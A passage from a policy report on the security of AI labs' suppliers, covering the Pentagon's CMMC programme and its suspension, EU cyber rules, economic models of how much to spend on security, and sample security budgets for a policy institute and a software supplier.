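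A buyer can also make it harder for an attacker to target particular machines. If a small cloud company orders servers "for OpenAI" six months ahead, everyone who handles the order knows which machines are worth altering. If the company instead buys standard models from a distributor's stock and assigns them to customers only after delivery, an attacker would have to alter many more machines to reach the right one. This works for ordinary servers, but the largest AI clusters use custom equipment made to order, so their buyers have to rely more on inspecting the factory.

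## What the Pentagon's supplier rules require and cost

A company that buys servers can ask the maker to protect its designs and check its firmware, but it usually has to take the maker's word for it. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has the same problem with tens of thousands of contractors. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to require many of them to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. In July 2026, the department suspended these assessments, four months before most were due to start.

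Few AI suppliers fall under CMMC, which protects defence information, but it is a useful large-scale example of a government trying to make suppliers protect information that foreign states want.

### Why contractors' own declarations were not enough

Under a standard contract clause, contractors with sensitive defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, the US standards institute, since the end of 2017. For years, contractors simply declared that they did. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, argued that intrusions since 2017 had shown self-declaration to be "not an effective deterrent". It linked many, and perhaps all, of the attacks to contractors' failure to put basic NIST controls in place.

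A contractor that overstates its security saves the cost of the missing controls, s, and risks a penalty F if the government finds out, which happens with probability q. The false declaration pays if

s > q × F

In November 2026 the aerospace contractor ILC Dover and a sister company agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they billed the government from 2018 to 2024 while knowingly failing to meet the requirements. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations included missing security plans and inaccurate self-assessments, but no breach. If the missing controls would have cost $200,000, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only when the chance of discovery is above about 1.5%. A small firm would probably face a smaller penalty, so that threshold would be higher.

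Many wrong declarations are probably honest mistakes by firms with no security staff, and fines do little to prevent those. An assessor who visits before the contract starts can catch both honest mistakes and deliberate false declarations.

### Three levels and who checks them

The level depends on the information a contractor holds. Federal contract information is non-public material that a contractor receives or produces under a government contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, though not secret, and includes many technical drawings and specifications. The requirements also apply to subcontractors who receive this information.

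| Level | Information | Requirements | Who was to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones, such as letting only authorised people use a system | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | NIST's 110 | The contractor or a private assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Certain CUI that needs more protection | The same 110 and 24 more | The Defense Department's own assessment centre, every three years |

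A nonprofit called the Cyber AB accredits the private assessors. A contractor's Level 2 score starts at 110 and loses points for each requirement it does not meet:

S = 110 − Σw

The weight w is 1, 3 or 5, depending on how much the gap matters. A contractor can get a provisional pass with a score of at least 88 if the gaps are mostly one-point items, and then has 180 days to close them. A firm can therefore start work with some paperwork unfinished, but not without something as basic as antivirus software.

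The department planned to introduce the checks in four yearly phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. According to the law firm Dorsey (2025), Phase 2 would have added private assessors a year later, and Phase 3 would have added government assessments for Level 3 in November 2027. Phase 4 was due in 2028.

The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, before it began, and its programme offices may now ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or 2, as National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. By late October a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

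The 110 requirements still bind contractors. On its *About CMMC* page, the Department of War promises "select government-led assessments" in the meantime.

### What compliance costs and what the estimates leave out

Officials and contractors often mean different things by the cost of CMMC. At Levels 1 and 2, the department's official estimates count the assessments and yearly statements of compliance, but not the work of meeting the requirements, because contractors were already supposed to have done it. That is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of a new rule, but a firm that never did the work has to pay for it as well as the assessment. Level 3 adds new requirements, so its estimates include the engineering needed to meet them.

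MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told Congress he was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. Spread over the three years that a certificate lasts, this is about $13,000 a year for each employee. If the company makes a 10% profit on defence work, it needs about $2 million of such work over the three years to cover the bill. A company with 500 staff would pay more in total but far less per person, because the cost of a security plan or an assessor's visit rises more slowly than the number of staff.

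CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that other suppliers told Reuters of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion. This kind of total is hard to interpret unless it separates the cost of CMMC from the cost of requirements that were already in force. Cancelling CMMC would save only the cost of CMMC itself, unless contractors go back to ignoring the earlier requirements.

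Part of the expense comes from poor labelling. If an agency marks a whole set of drawings as CUI when only one page is sensitive, every system that handles the set needs Level 2 protection. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a Georgia machining firm, testified that she has to send drawings to specialists such as heat treaters, and cannot remove the sensitive parts without removing details they need. If a heat treater cannot afford Level 2, she loses a supplier. Lattie said the department's task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

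### Level 3 requirements aimed at state-level attackers

CMMC's levels do not correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5, but Level 3 was written with state-level attackers in mind. Its 24 extra requirements come from a NIST supplement about advanced persistent threats, a common term for such attackers. Three of these requirements would have helped in cases like the theft from NXP.

**Allowing access only from the organisation's own devices** should block someone who logs in from their own computer, even with a stolen password and a correct code. NXP's attackers started with leaked passwords and redirected codes, so a well-designed device check would probably have blocked that route. It would not stop an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop. It also prevents staff from reading sensitive files on their own phones, which they will dislike.

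**A security team on duty at all hours.** A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time staff, or about five with holidays. If each costs $150,000 a year, the watch costs $750,000 a year. Constant watch can cut the response time to an alarm from a weekend to a few minutes, which matters most when an intruder is about to copy or destroy something. NIST allows remote and on-call staff, so a small firm can share a team with a security provider's other customers.

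In **threat hunting**, analysts assume that an intruder is already inside the network and search for traces, such as an administrator's account that has started to open design files. Automatic alarms detect only the kinds of activity that someone anticipated, so hunts can find intruders that the alarms miss. Regular hunts might have found NXP's intruders in the first year, well before the airline investigation did. But hunts require experienced analysts and good records, and finding nothing does not prove that no intruder is there.

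The suspension also covers Level 3 assessments, so the department may not currently require them in new contracts. Contractors can still adopt these measures, but they would pay for them while competitors might not.

### Readiness, departures and breaches

Contractors and assessors were far from ready for Phase 2. The department expected more than 76,000 contractors to need Level 2 certification, and fewer than 1,100 had it by February 2026, according to Ancitus, a vendor with an interest in making the deadline look urgent. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only around 100 private assessment organisations in May. Because certificates last three years, each organisation would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year, or one every working day, to cover all the contractors. Waiting lists and high fees were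 therefore predictable even if every contractor had been willing to seek certification.

Four months before the suspension, Congress's audit office, the GAO, urged the department to address outside factors that could impede the programme (*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity*, 2026).

It is less clear how many contractors have left. The Department of War said in July that compliance was "forcing innovative companies out", and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited Small Business Administration reports on costs. The suppliers who spoke to Reuters said they were reconsidering defence work, but they may not leave. More than half of the 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, but firms that found CMMC a burden had more reason to respond. A count of firms that stopped bidding, with their reasons, would be better evidence.

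But MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, 78% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, while 22% had delayed or slowed down. Suppliers who answer an assessor's survey probably favour assessments more than most. Even so, only about 44% of respondents mentioned better security as a benefit of Level 2 (58% of the three-quarters who saw value in it beyond eligibility for contracts).

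No public study appears to have compared breaches at certified and uncertified firms. A good comparison would be hard because firms that certify early may already be better run, and firms with better monitoring find more of their breaches, which could make certification look harmful. There would also be few breaches to compare. If 3% of uncertified contractors suffer a serious breach each year, a group of 1,100 would have about 33. If certification prevents a third of these, a certified group of the same size would have about 22, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that large in a single year. The department would need several years of consistent incident reports from both groups, and it should start collecting them before it decides whether to bring back the outside assessments.

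### Compliance and security

SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform* quotes Davies as saying "Compliance doesn't equal security". She objects that CMMC checks a company at one moment, while threats change continually. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), she wants something more dynamic, especially because of attacks that use advanced AI.

She is right that a firm can pass and still be easy to attack. The NIST list requires a second login step, for example, but accepts one-time codes, so a contractor could meet the requirement and still lose an account to the sort of relayed login TA419 used. Assessors can also judge only what they can see, so a firm may spend money on documents when it ought to replace an old router.

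CMMC's defenders reply that most firms have not reached the point where this matters. MITRE claims that attackers got in because basic protections were missing, and an assessor can check for those. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) also argues against loosening the standard now. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, helped create CMMC, so she is defending her own work. The Cyber AB accredits assessors, so it has a financial interest in the program. But its *Response to the DoW’s Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* accepts some of the criticism and supports cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations.

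The defenders have the better argument about outside assessments, though not about the standard itself. The pause has removed the independent assessor without making the checks more continuous, because the remaining self-assessments also cover only a single moment and, at Level 2, take place only every three years. If the problem is login codes that attackers can relay, the department could require passkeys and keep the assessors.

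Contractors' computers could automatically report each day whether they have the latest updates. The department would learn much more from this than from a visit every three years, but a central record of every contractor's unpatched machines would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. It would be safer for each contractor to keep the details and report only whether it meets the standard, with occasional inspections to confirm it.

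### What AI suppliers could take from CMMC

The trouble over CUI suggests that a buyer should decide exactly what needs protecting before it sets requirements. If an AI laboratory marked everything it sent to suppliers as confidential, the firm that installs its cooling pipes would need the same security as the firm that receives its training data. A short list would work better, and might include unreleased models, training data, chip designs, access keys and unpublished test results. The laboratory would have to say which files contain them.

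Lattie and another witness, Dave Dimlich, proposed secure online workspaces where small suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own protected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar when they give evaluators laptops. Online workspaces are probably the cheapest way to protect a small supplier whose work can be done on a screen, but Giddens pointed out that her machinists still need printed drawings.

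A government that wants AI suppliers certified needs assessors in place before it sets a deadline. It could start with the few dozen suppliers whose compromise would do the most damage and add others as the number of assessors grows.

Buyers can also set requirements without a law. In Redspin's survey, only 23% of the large contractors that hire subcontractors said they were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for them, though another 40% had not decided. A laboratory could make outside assessments a condition of its contracts, though it has more influence over a start-up that depends on its business than over Nvidia, which has many other customers.

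CMMC is a poor model for defending against some attacks on AI suppliers, because its main purpose is to keep information confidential. A software package that thousands of companies download contains nothing secret, but its users need to know that nobody has altered it. CMMC Level 3 also would not have kept Amazon's data centres running after the drone strikes.

### European rules, a chip-industry standard and a US proposal

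Several other rules, and one proposal, deal with what CMMC leaves out.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Safe default settings, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | The maker for most products; an outside body for some riskier ones |
| NIS2 | Mostly organisations in listed sectors in the EU with 50 or more staff | Security measures, including for suppliers; incident reports | National authorities |
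| SEMI E187 | Makers of chip-factory equipment, if their customers ask for it | Supported operating systems, network security, malware protection, logs | The buyer |
| ARI's proposal | AI developers, AI data centres, chip designers and makers, and services that run models | Incident reports; security standards still to be written | A US agency still to be chosen |

The Cyber Resilience Act would have been the most relevant to the flaw in AMI's management controllers. It makes manufacturers keep a record of the software components in their products and fix flaws without delay. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. While the EU was drafting the act, many security experts objected that this would give governments details of unrepaired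 flaws, which spies could steal. Authorities can limit this risk by asking for few technical details in the first warning.

NIS2 regulates organisations rather than products. It covers cloud and data-centre companies and electronics manufacturers, so it probably applies to NXP's operations in the Netherlands. Managers must approve the security measures and can be held responsible for failures, which makes it harder for them to treat a break-in as solely the IT department's responsibility. Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU country has to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline.

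SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, published the E187 standard in 2022 after work by members in Taiwan. The 2018 infection at TSMC had spread from a new machine that staff connected without checking it for malware. Under E187, equipment makers scan their machines before delivery. The standard is voluntary, but a large chipmaker can make it binding by including it in purchase orders. Scanning new machines helps keep a factory running but does little to protect the chip designs on the office network.

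In *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside sectors such as energy and communications. One federal agency would then coordinate the protection of AI companies, share threat intelligence with them and help write standards. Companies in the sector would have to report serious incidents under a 2022 law. ARI argues that laboratories have good commercial reasons to protect themselves, but that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". The attack on Mercor supports this, because its customers' own defences could not protect files that Mercor held.

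ARI applies a four-part test from CISA. A new sector should be coherent, its disruption should cause severe harm, existing rules should be inadequate, and coordination should help. Coherence is the hardest part for AI to meet. In 2024 the government declined to make space systems a sector because, officials said, space was already part of "many different sectors". The same is true of much of AI, including data centres and chip factories. ARI replies that no existing regulator handles risks like the theft of model weights or the poisoning of training data. That is a good reason to give one agency responsibility for laboratories, but a weaker reason to move data centres into a new sector, because their main dangers are still power cuts, intruders and missiles.

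A designation would also not fund anything by itself. ARI asks Congress to fund research on security technology and to have CISA set up a task force that audits AI data centres and develops enforceable standards. Without these measures, a designation would mainly give suppliers better warnings and require them to report attacks.

### Suppliers that no rule covers

Volunteers who maintain free software have no duties under any of these rules. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts non-commercial open-source work and makes companies check the packages they put into their products. That is fair to the volunteers, but it does not give them a second person to approve releases.

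These rules mostly don't cover firms that provide training data or expert labour, such as Mercor, either. The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not apply to them because they sell a service, and their work is not in one of NIS2's listed sectors. CMMC would apply to them only through a defence contract. ARI's definition might include them, because it covers organisations whose main purpose is to develop or train AI.

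Outside evaluators and policy institutes are usually too small for NIS2, which also covers research organisations only if they do applied research for commercial use. The new state laws on audits of AI developers make outsiders examine the developers but don't address the outsiders' own security. However, Cummings (2026) notes in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that the November deadline applied to institutions as well as companies, so a university centre that handles CUI for the Pentagon has to meet the 110 requirements. The same centre's work for an AI laboratory would not trigger those requirements.

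The largest gap in these rules is probably American chip designers' unpublished work. CMMC exempts contracts that are only for ordinary commercial products, so a company can sell standard chips to the Pentagon without meeting its requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of the finished chip, and NIS2 covers operations in the EU. A designer in California could therefore lose the plans for its next AI chip, as NXP lost its designs, without having broken any of these rules. Unless it also does sensitive defence work, its security depends on its own judgement and its customers' contracts.

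## How much to spend, and who should pay

An organisation that no rule covers has to decide for itself how much to spend on security. The standard model for this decision comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In the model, each extra dollar spent on security reduces the expected loss from a breach by less than the dollar before, so eventually an extra dollar saves less than a dollar.

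### The Gordon–Loeb model

Suppose a firm has one set of information to protect. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the probability of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

This is largest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb worked out the best z for two broad classes of breach function:

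S = v / (az + 1)^b and S = v^(az + 1)

Here a and b measure how well the spending works. In both classes, the best spending never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $600,000 should therefore spend at most about $221,000, and usually much less.

In the second class, protecting information that is very likely to get out anyway can also be a mistake. In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical examples, the best amount to spend is zero if v is above about 0.7. A draft that an institute has sent to forty outside reviewers may be that vulnerable. Sending it to fewer people would do more good than buying better protection for the institute's own copy.

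Ebel and Mitra (2022) report in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* that other mathematicians have since proved the 37% limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed exceptions to the limit in which the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, or nearly 100% if one relaxes a technical condition. In the most extreme examples, the last dollar is almost as useful as the first, and enough money removes the threat completely. Some real purchases are a bit like this. If 30 old laptops are equally likely to let in malware, replacing the last one is worth about as much as replacing the first.

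The limit also assumes that a firm can buy security in small pieces. A small institute that needs its first specialist may have to choose between paying a full salary and spending nothing, and this fixed cost can raise the best amount to spend above 37%.

### Harm to others

In an invented example, v is 0.3, an attack is certain, and S = v/(az + 1) with a = 0.00001 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. The best spending is then

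z* = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

If the organisation counts only its own loss of $2 million, it should spend about $145,000. If it also counts $20 million of harm to others, such as customers whose files it holds, it should spend about $712,000.

| | Counting only its own loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending | $145,000 | $712,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 12.2% | 3.7% |
| Its own expected loss | $245,000 | $74,000 |
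| Others' expected loss | $2.45 million | $739,000 |

The extra $567,000 saves the organisation only $171,000, so a sensible manager would not spend it. But it saves other people $1.71 million. Customers, funders or governments would have to cover at least the $396,000 difference, and would still save far more than they paid.

For state attacks, v and L are barely known. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities, and they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) separates the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds. This is useful because an institute can test its own defences, but only the foreign intelligence service knows whether it is targeting the institute. The paper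 also cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost nearly $5 million in 2024, but that average covers commercial breaches and is a poor guide to the loss from a stolen draft on export controls.

The best spending in the example grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so an error in L leads to a proportionally smaller error in spending. If the true total loss were ten times as large, the best spending would rise about three and a half times, from $712,000 to about $2.5 million. That range is still far too wide for setting a budget. The model is more useful for showing that an organisation which considers only its own losses will spend too little.

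### Attackers who react to defences

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, but a real attacker can try again or give up. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker chooses how many attempts to make. Each costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. The attacker does not bother to try if

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

If an attempt costs $10,000 and an institute's mail is worth $1 million to a foreign service, the service gives up once each attempt has less than about a 1% chance of success. An institute with strong login security could plausibly achieve that. If a laboratory's model weights are worth $1 billion, the threshold is 0.001%, which the laboratory probably can't achieve.

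As the institute improves its defences, the number of attempts against it can rise before it falls. With the institute's numbers, the attacker makes the most attempts, about 37, when each has a 2.7% chance of success. The attacker needs fewer attempts against an easier target and has less reason to keep trying against a harder one. An institute that receives more phishing after improving its defences may therefore be making progress.

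Ebel and Mitra find that a defender facing this kind of attacker should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends. However, Ebel and Mitra assume the attacker compares costs and gains in money. A state that badly wants one document before a summit may keep attacking long after a criminal would have stopped.

Attacks also tend to come in clusters. Callegaro and colleagues model this by having each attack temporarily raise the chance of another, and find that adjusting spending in response to attacks does significantly better than following a fixed plan. Their model is meant for a large organisation that faces a huge number of attacks, but a small institute can apply the same idea by reserving some money to spend in the weeks after someone in its field reports an attempt.

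### A budget for a 30-person policy institute

Some of the prices are public. Yubico sells basic hardware keys for logins from $29. According to Charity Charge, a company that serves nonprofits, Google gives its Workspace office software to eligible nonprofits for free and charges them $6.16 per user a month for Business Plus, an edition with more security features.

The largest expense is employing an information security specialist, which probably costs about $160,000 a year. This estimate starts from the 2021 median salary for US information security analysts, which was over $100,000 according to Bloomfield's career guide for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and adds pay rises since then, taxes and benefits. The remaining figures are rough estimates, and actual quotes could easily differ by half.

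| Stage | Purchase | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First month | Two hardware keys per person, at $29 each | $1,740 |
| | Workspace Business Plus for 30 people | $2,220 |
| | Five days of outside help to set up accounts and turn off weak logins | $6,000 |
| 2. By month three | Software to update and protect laptops, at $150 each | $4,500 |
| | Replacements for six devices that no longer get updates | $6,000 |
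| | Separate phones for the five people most at risk from spyware | $4,000 |
| 3. By month six | Encrypted archive, backups and two years of sign-in records | $4,000 |
| | One day per person to sort and delete old files | $13,500 |
| 4. By month twelve | Half of a security specialist's time, shared with another institute | $80,000 |
| | Outside monitoring service | $9,000 |
| | Contract with an incident-response firm | $10,000 |
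| | Test by hired hackers | $15,000 |
| | Reserve for the weeks after an attempt | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $166,000** |

The first three stages cost about $42,000 together, and nearly a third of that is staff time. They come first because they are cheap and deal with attacks that policy experts have already faced.

Stage 1 would stop most amateurs and a state group that relies on stolen logins, as TA419 did in July 2026. It comes before any training because even people who recognise phishing make mistakes. In 2016 John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake warning about his Gmail password. Bloomfield recounts that an aide knew it was phishing but replied that the email was "legitimate". The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". APT28, the Russian group that later broke into the French think tank, got about 60,000 emails. If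 Podesta's account had accepted only a hardware key, it would probably have been safe despite the typo.

Stage 2 would stop most attackers who send malicious files, including the 2024 group and probably TA415. Stage 3 would leave even the best hackers less to find, though it would not keep anybody out.

Stage 4 gives the institute a reasonable chance of catching a professional team that has already got in. The specialist has to understand what the institute is worried about. In the discussion of Bloomfield's guide, one contributor describes an organisation with altruistic goals whose contractors wrote security rules telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale, although the organisation wanted security for other reasons. A shared specialist who knows AI policy is less likely to make this kind of mistake than a different contractor every year.

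Nothing in this budget would reliably stop a leading state that gave the institute high priority.

### Free protection, and spyware on phones

The institute can also use free services.

| Programme | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Protection | Requires a passkey or hardware key and restricts other apps' access to mail and files | Anyone with a personal Google account; staff with work accounts if their administrator allows it |
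| Apple's Lockdown Mode | Turns off features of iPhones, iPads and Macs that spyware often exploits | Anyone with a recent device |
| Microsoft AccountGuard | Warns members when a state-level attacker targets their accounts | Political organisations and some others, such as think tanks, in certain countries, if they use Microsoft 365 |
| Cloudflare's Project Galileo | Mainly keeps websites online when attackers flood them with traffic | Nonprofits and public-interest groups at risk, if Cloudflare accepts their application |

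All four programmes are meant for organisations like a nonprofit policy institute, but the institute should get confirmation from Microsoft or Cloudflare before it leaves anything out of its budget. AccountGuard would be of little use to the institute in the table, which uses Google's software. Project Galileo is worth having for a public website, but does little against spies who want to read email. A commercial supplier can normally use only the first two programmes.

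Google's free Workspace offer generally excludes universities, so a university research centre would have to use university software and ask the university's IT department for the stricter settings.

Phone spyware needs its own line in the budget because secure logins do not stop it. According to Ladish and Heim, one version of Pegasus gave attackers full control of an iPhone without the owner clicking anything, so they could read messages and listen in. States paid millions of dollars for Pegasus, but using it on one more researcher cost much less.

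Lockdown Mode makes a phone harder to hack by blocking most message attachments and some web functions. Some websites will load slowly or not work, and colleagues will complain that their files do not arrive. Most staff only need to keep their phones updated. The five people who talk to officials or travel to risky places should turn on Lockdown Mode and use a separate phone with no old messages or personal accounts on it. For very sensitive discussions, everyone can leave their phones outside the room, which costs nothing.

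### A budget for a 150-person software supplier

A supplier whose software runs inside AI laboratories has to protect its releases first. Its engineers also need security keys that work with a wider range of systems. Yubico's *YubiKey 5 NFC* lists a price of $58 per key, with a 6% discount for 200 or more. Yubico also sells a device that stores the secret keys for signing software, starting at $650. As with the institute, most of the other figures are estimates.

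| Stage | Purchase | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First month | 300 hardware keys for 150 people | $16,400 |
| | Ten days of outside help to set up accounts | $12,000 |
| 2. By month four | An engineer to secure the build system | $200,000 |
| | A security analyst | $160,000 |
| | Separate build machines | $30,000 |
| | Tools to check and delay new packages | $25,000 |
| | Two devices to hold signing keys | $1,300 |
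| 3. By month eight | Software to update and protect laptops | $22,500 |
| | Outside monitoring service | $45,000 |
| | Storage for sign-in and release records | $15,000 |
| 4. By month twelve | Test of the release system by hired hackers | $40,000 |
| | Independent audit | $50,000 |
| | Contract with an incident-response firm | $25,000 |
| | A one-day recovery drill for 20 people | $12,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $654,000** |

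Stage 1 would stop attackers who try leaked passwords, as NXP's attackers did at first. Stage 2 would stop a group like TeamPCP from stealing a long-lived publishing password, and would make it much harder for a more skilled team to alter a release. Stage 2 comes before securing the laptops because an infected release harms everyone who installs it, while an infected laptop mostly harms the supplier.

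Stage 3 is meant to stop patient intruders, such as major criminal groups and states running less ambitious operations. Stage 4 should reveal mistakes in the first three stages, though it would not stop anyone directly. An operation like the one against SolarWinds might still succeed.

The analyst should keep a list of every key the company uses and check each week that old ones no longer work, so that the company does not repeat LiteLLM's mistake. This work is dull, and a company with only one security person will tend to put it off.

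The supplier spends about $4,400 per employee on security, and the institute about $5,500, even though the institute shares its specialist and gets cheaper software. If the institute cannot find anyone to share the specialist with, it pays another $80,000. Small organisations therefore benefit most from buying security together.

### Who should pay

As a rough rule, an organisation should pay for the security that saves it money, and those a breach would harm should pay for the rest. But according to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), some of what a defender gains from better protection comes from attackers moving on to somebody else. If TA419 responds to one institute's new logins by attacking another institute instead, a funder that supports both has gained little.

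*The Adversarial Discount* also argues that organisations spend too little on detecting attacks that are visible only when many victims compare what they see. It supports this by analogy and doesn't formally model how organisations would share information. But the TA419 case fits, because its targets were spread over a handful of organisations. A funder should therefore give some preference to shared monitoring and quick warnings, which help everyone in a field.

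**Grant-makers** are the natural choice to pay for security at policy institutes and nonprofit evaluators. If ten institutes each hire a half-time specialist, they spend $800,000 a year in total. A funder could employ three full-time specialists to serve all ten for $480,000, and those specialists would notice if several institutes received the same suspicious message. However, an attacker who compromised the shared team could get into all ten institutes, so each institute should keep its own administrator accounts and give the team only limited access. The funder should also not be able to read its grantees' mail through the team. Grant-makers need protection too because, as Bloomfield points out, they hold sensitive information about their grantees' strategies.

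**AI laboratories** should pay suppliers through their contracts. If four laboratories would bear most of the harm in the invented example, each could pay $142,000 a year towards the gap of $567,000. But, as with shared packages, each would prefer the others to pay. The simplest solution is for the supplier to include the cost in its price, provided the contract specifies what the money is for, since the supplier may otherwise treat it as extra profit. Laboratories are less suitable as funders of policy institutes, because the institutes' advice on regulating them would lose credibility. It is less of a problem for laboratories to lend evaluators equipment for one project.

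Insurers pay for breaches, so they have a good reason to demand basic protection. But if a policy covers only the institute's own $2 million loss, the insurer also has no reason to ask for more than the $145,000 level of security. A participant in the discussion of Bloomfield's guide recalls the security chief of a large technology company suggesting cyber insurance for AI laboratories. This would protect a laboratory's finances but not the people harmed by a stolen model. Insurance may also not pay out when a state is responsible. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that severely damage a country's ability to function.

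Liability could make insurers care more about harm to outsiders. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* uses legal cases to assess how much of the harm their breaches do to others organisations have to pay for. The share is probably tiny for policy institutes, because a ministry whose plans leak through an institute is more likely to stop sharing its papers than to sue.

Governments should pay for the harm that nobody else has a reason to cover, such as damage to a country's negotiating position. When they commission research, they can include security in the fee, which might have helped the French think tank. They can also warn likely targets, because they often learn of attacks first. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, treats harm to others as a reason to regulate, because businesses leave it out of their decisions.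 But the Pentagon's experience with CMMC shows that a rule without money or assessors mainly creates costs and delays. An institute that criticises government policy would also be safer getting the money through an independent body.

### Whether a determined state will get in anyway

A commenter on Ladish and Heim's article, who had worked at two of the largest American technology companies, argued that an organisation probably cannot prevent attacks by states without a state's help. Even the CIA and NSA have not caught every mole. No institute can afford the measures this commenter thought real security would require: designing and making its own hardware and software, and having several people approve every change in case some of them are spies.

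This is right about the targets a leading state wants most. But states also run cheap operations like TA419's, which a $29 security key would have stopped. If an institute makes cheap attacks fail, the state has to use an expensive one or give up, and for most institutes it may well give up.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) concludes that better response can improve the outcome even if break-ins remain just as frequent, so an institute can benefit from spending on response alone. If it finds an intruder after three months instead of two years, for instance, it cuts the time its mail is exposed by seven-eighths.

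A state would spend millions to get only a few things, such as a laboratory's unpublished training methods. A small organisation should refuse to hold a copy of these unless it needs one.

### Whether the money would do more good in research

The institute's $166,000 would pay for roughly one more researcher, or about 3% more research for a group of 30. That is a meaningful amount of research to give up, and some security spending is not worth it.

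The first three stages are easy to justify because they cost $42,000, and an institute could lose far more than that in staff time after a single break-in. Stage 4 costs $124,000 and is harder to justify. If it lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach by five percentage points, such a breach would have to do about $2.5 million of damage for the stage to pay for itself. An institute that publishes everything and holds no one else's secrets would probably not suffer that much, so it should stop after stage 3 and hire a researcher instead. If an institute keeps officials' comments on draft rules, a breach could do that much damage, mostly to other people, and the institute should ask those people or its funders to contribute.

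Stage 4 may also be hard to buy quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that many countries are short of security specialists, so an organisation that waits for the first attack may find nobody to hire. A sensible compromise is to agree now to share a specialist, starting with one day a week.

### Whether small teams should leave security to cloud providers

The same commenter recommended that small companies use Google's office software, its strictest account protection, its cloud computers and Chromebooks, which are simple laptops that run mostly web programs. The commenter estimated that this would give them 80–90% of the practical protection that Google's own staff have. The figure is a guess, but the advice is good for a policy institute, whose staff mostly write documents and email. TA415's hidden script would not have run on a Chromebook. An institute could reasonably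 choose Chromebooks when it has to replace devices in stage 2.

However, a provider doesn't know which former colleague should lose access or which old interview notes the institute should delete. An attacker who logs in with a stolen session may also look like an ordinary user to the provider. The institute would have to manage access, delete old notes and watch for intruders whichever provider it chose, and this work takes up a good part of its budget.

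Cloud services solve less of the problem for a software supplier. The provider protects the computers, but the supplier writes the program that runs on them and decides which packages go into it, so a flaw in that software can still let attackers in. The commenter mentions a common machine-learning tool that, by default, accepted commands from anyone on the internet.

If everybody relies on the same few providers, one break-in can also affect many customers. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read mail at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. The customers could not have prevented this through their own login settings. Microsoft or Google would still run a small institute's mail much better than the institute could, so it should keep using one of them and store its most sensitive files in the encrypted archive.
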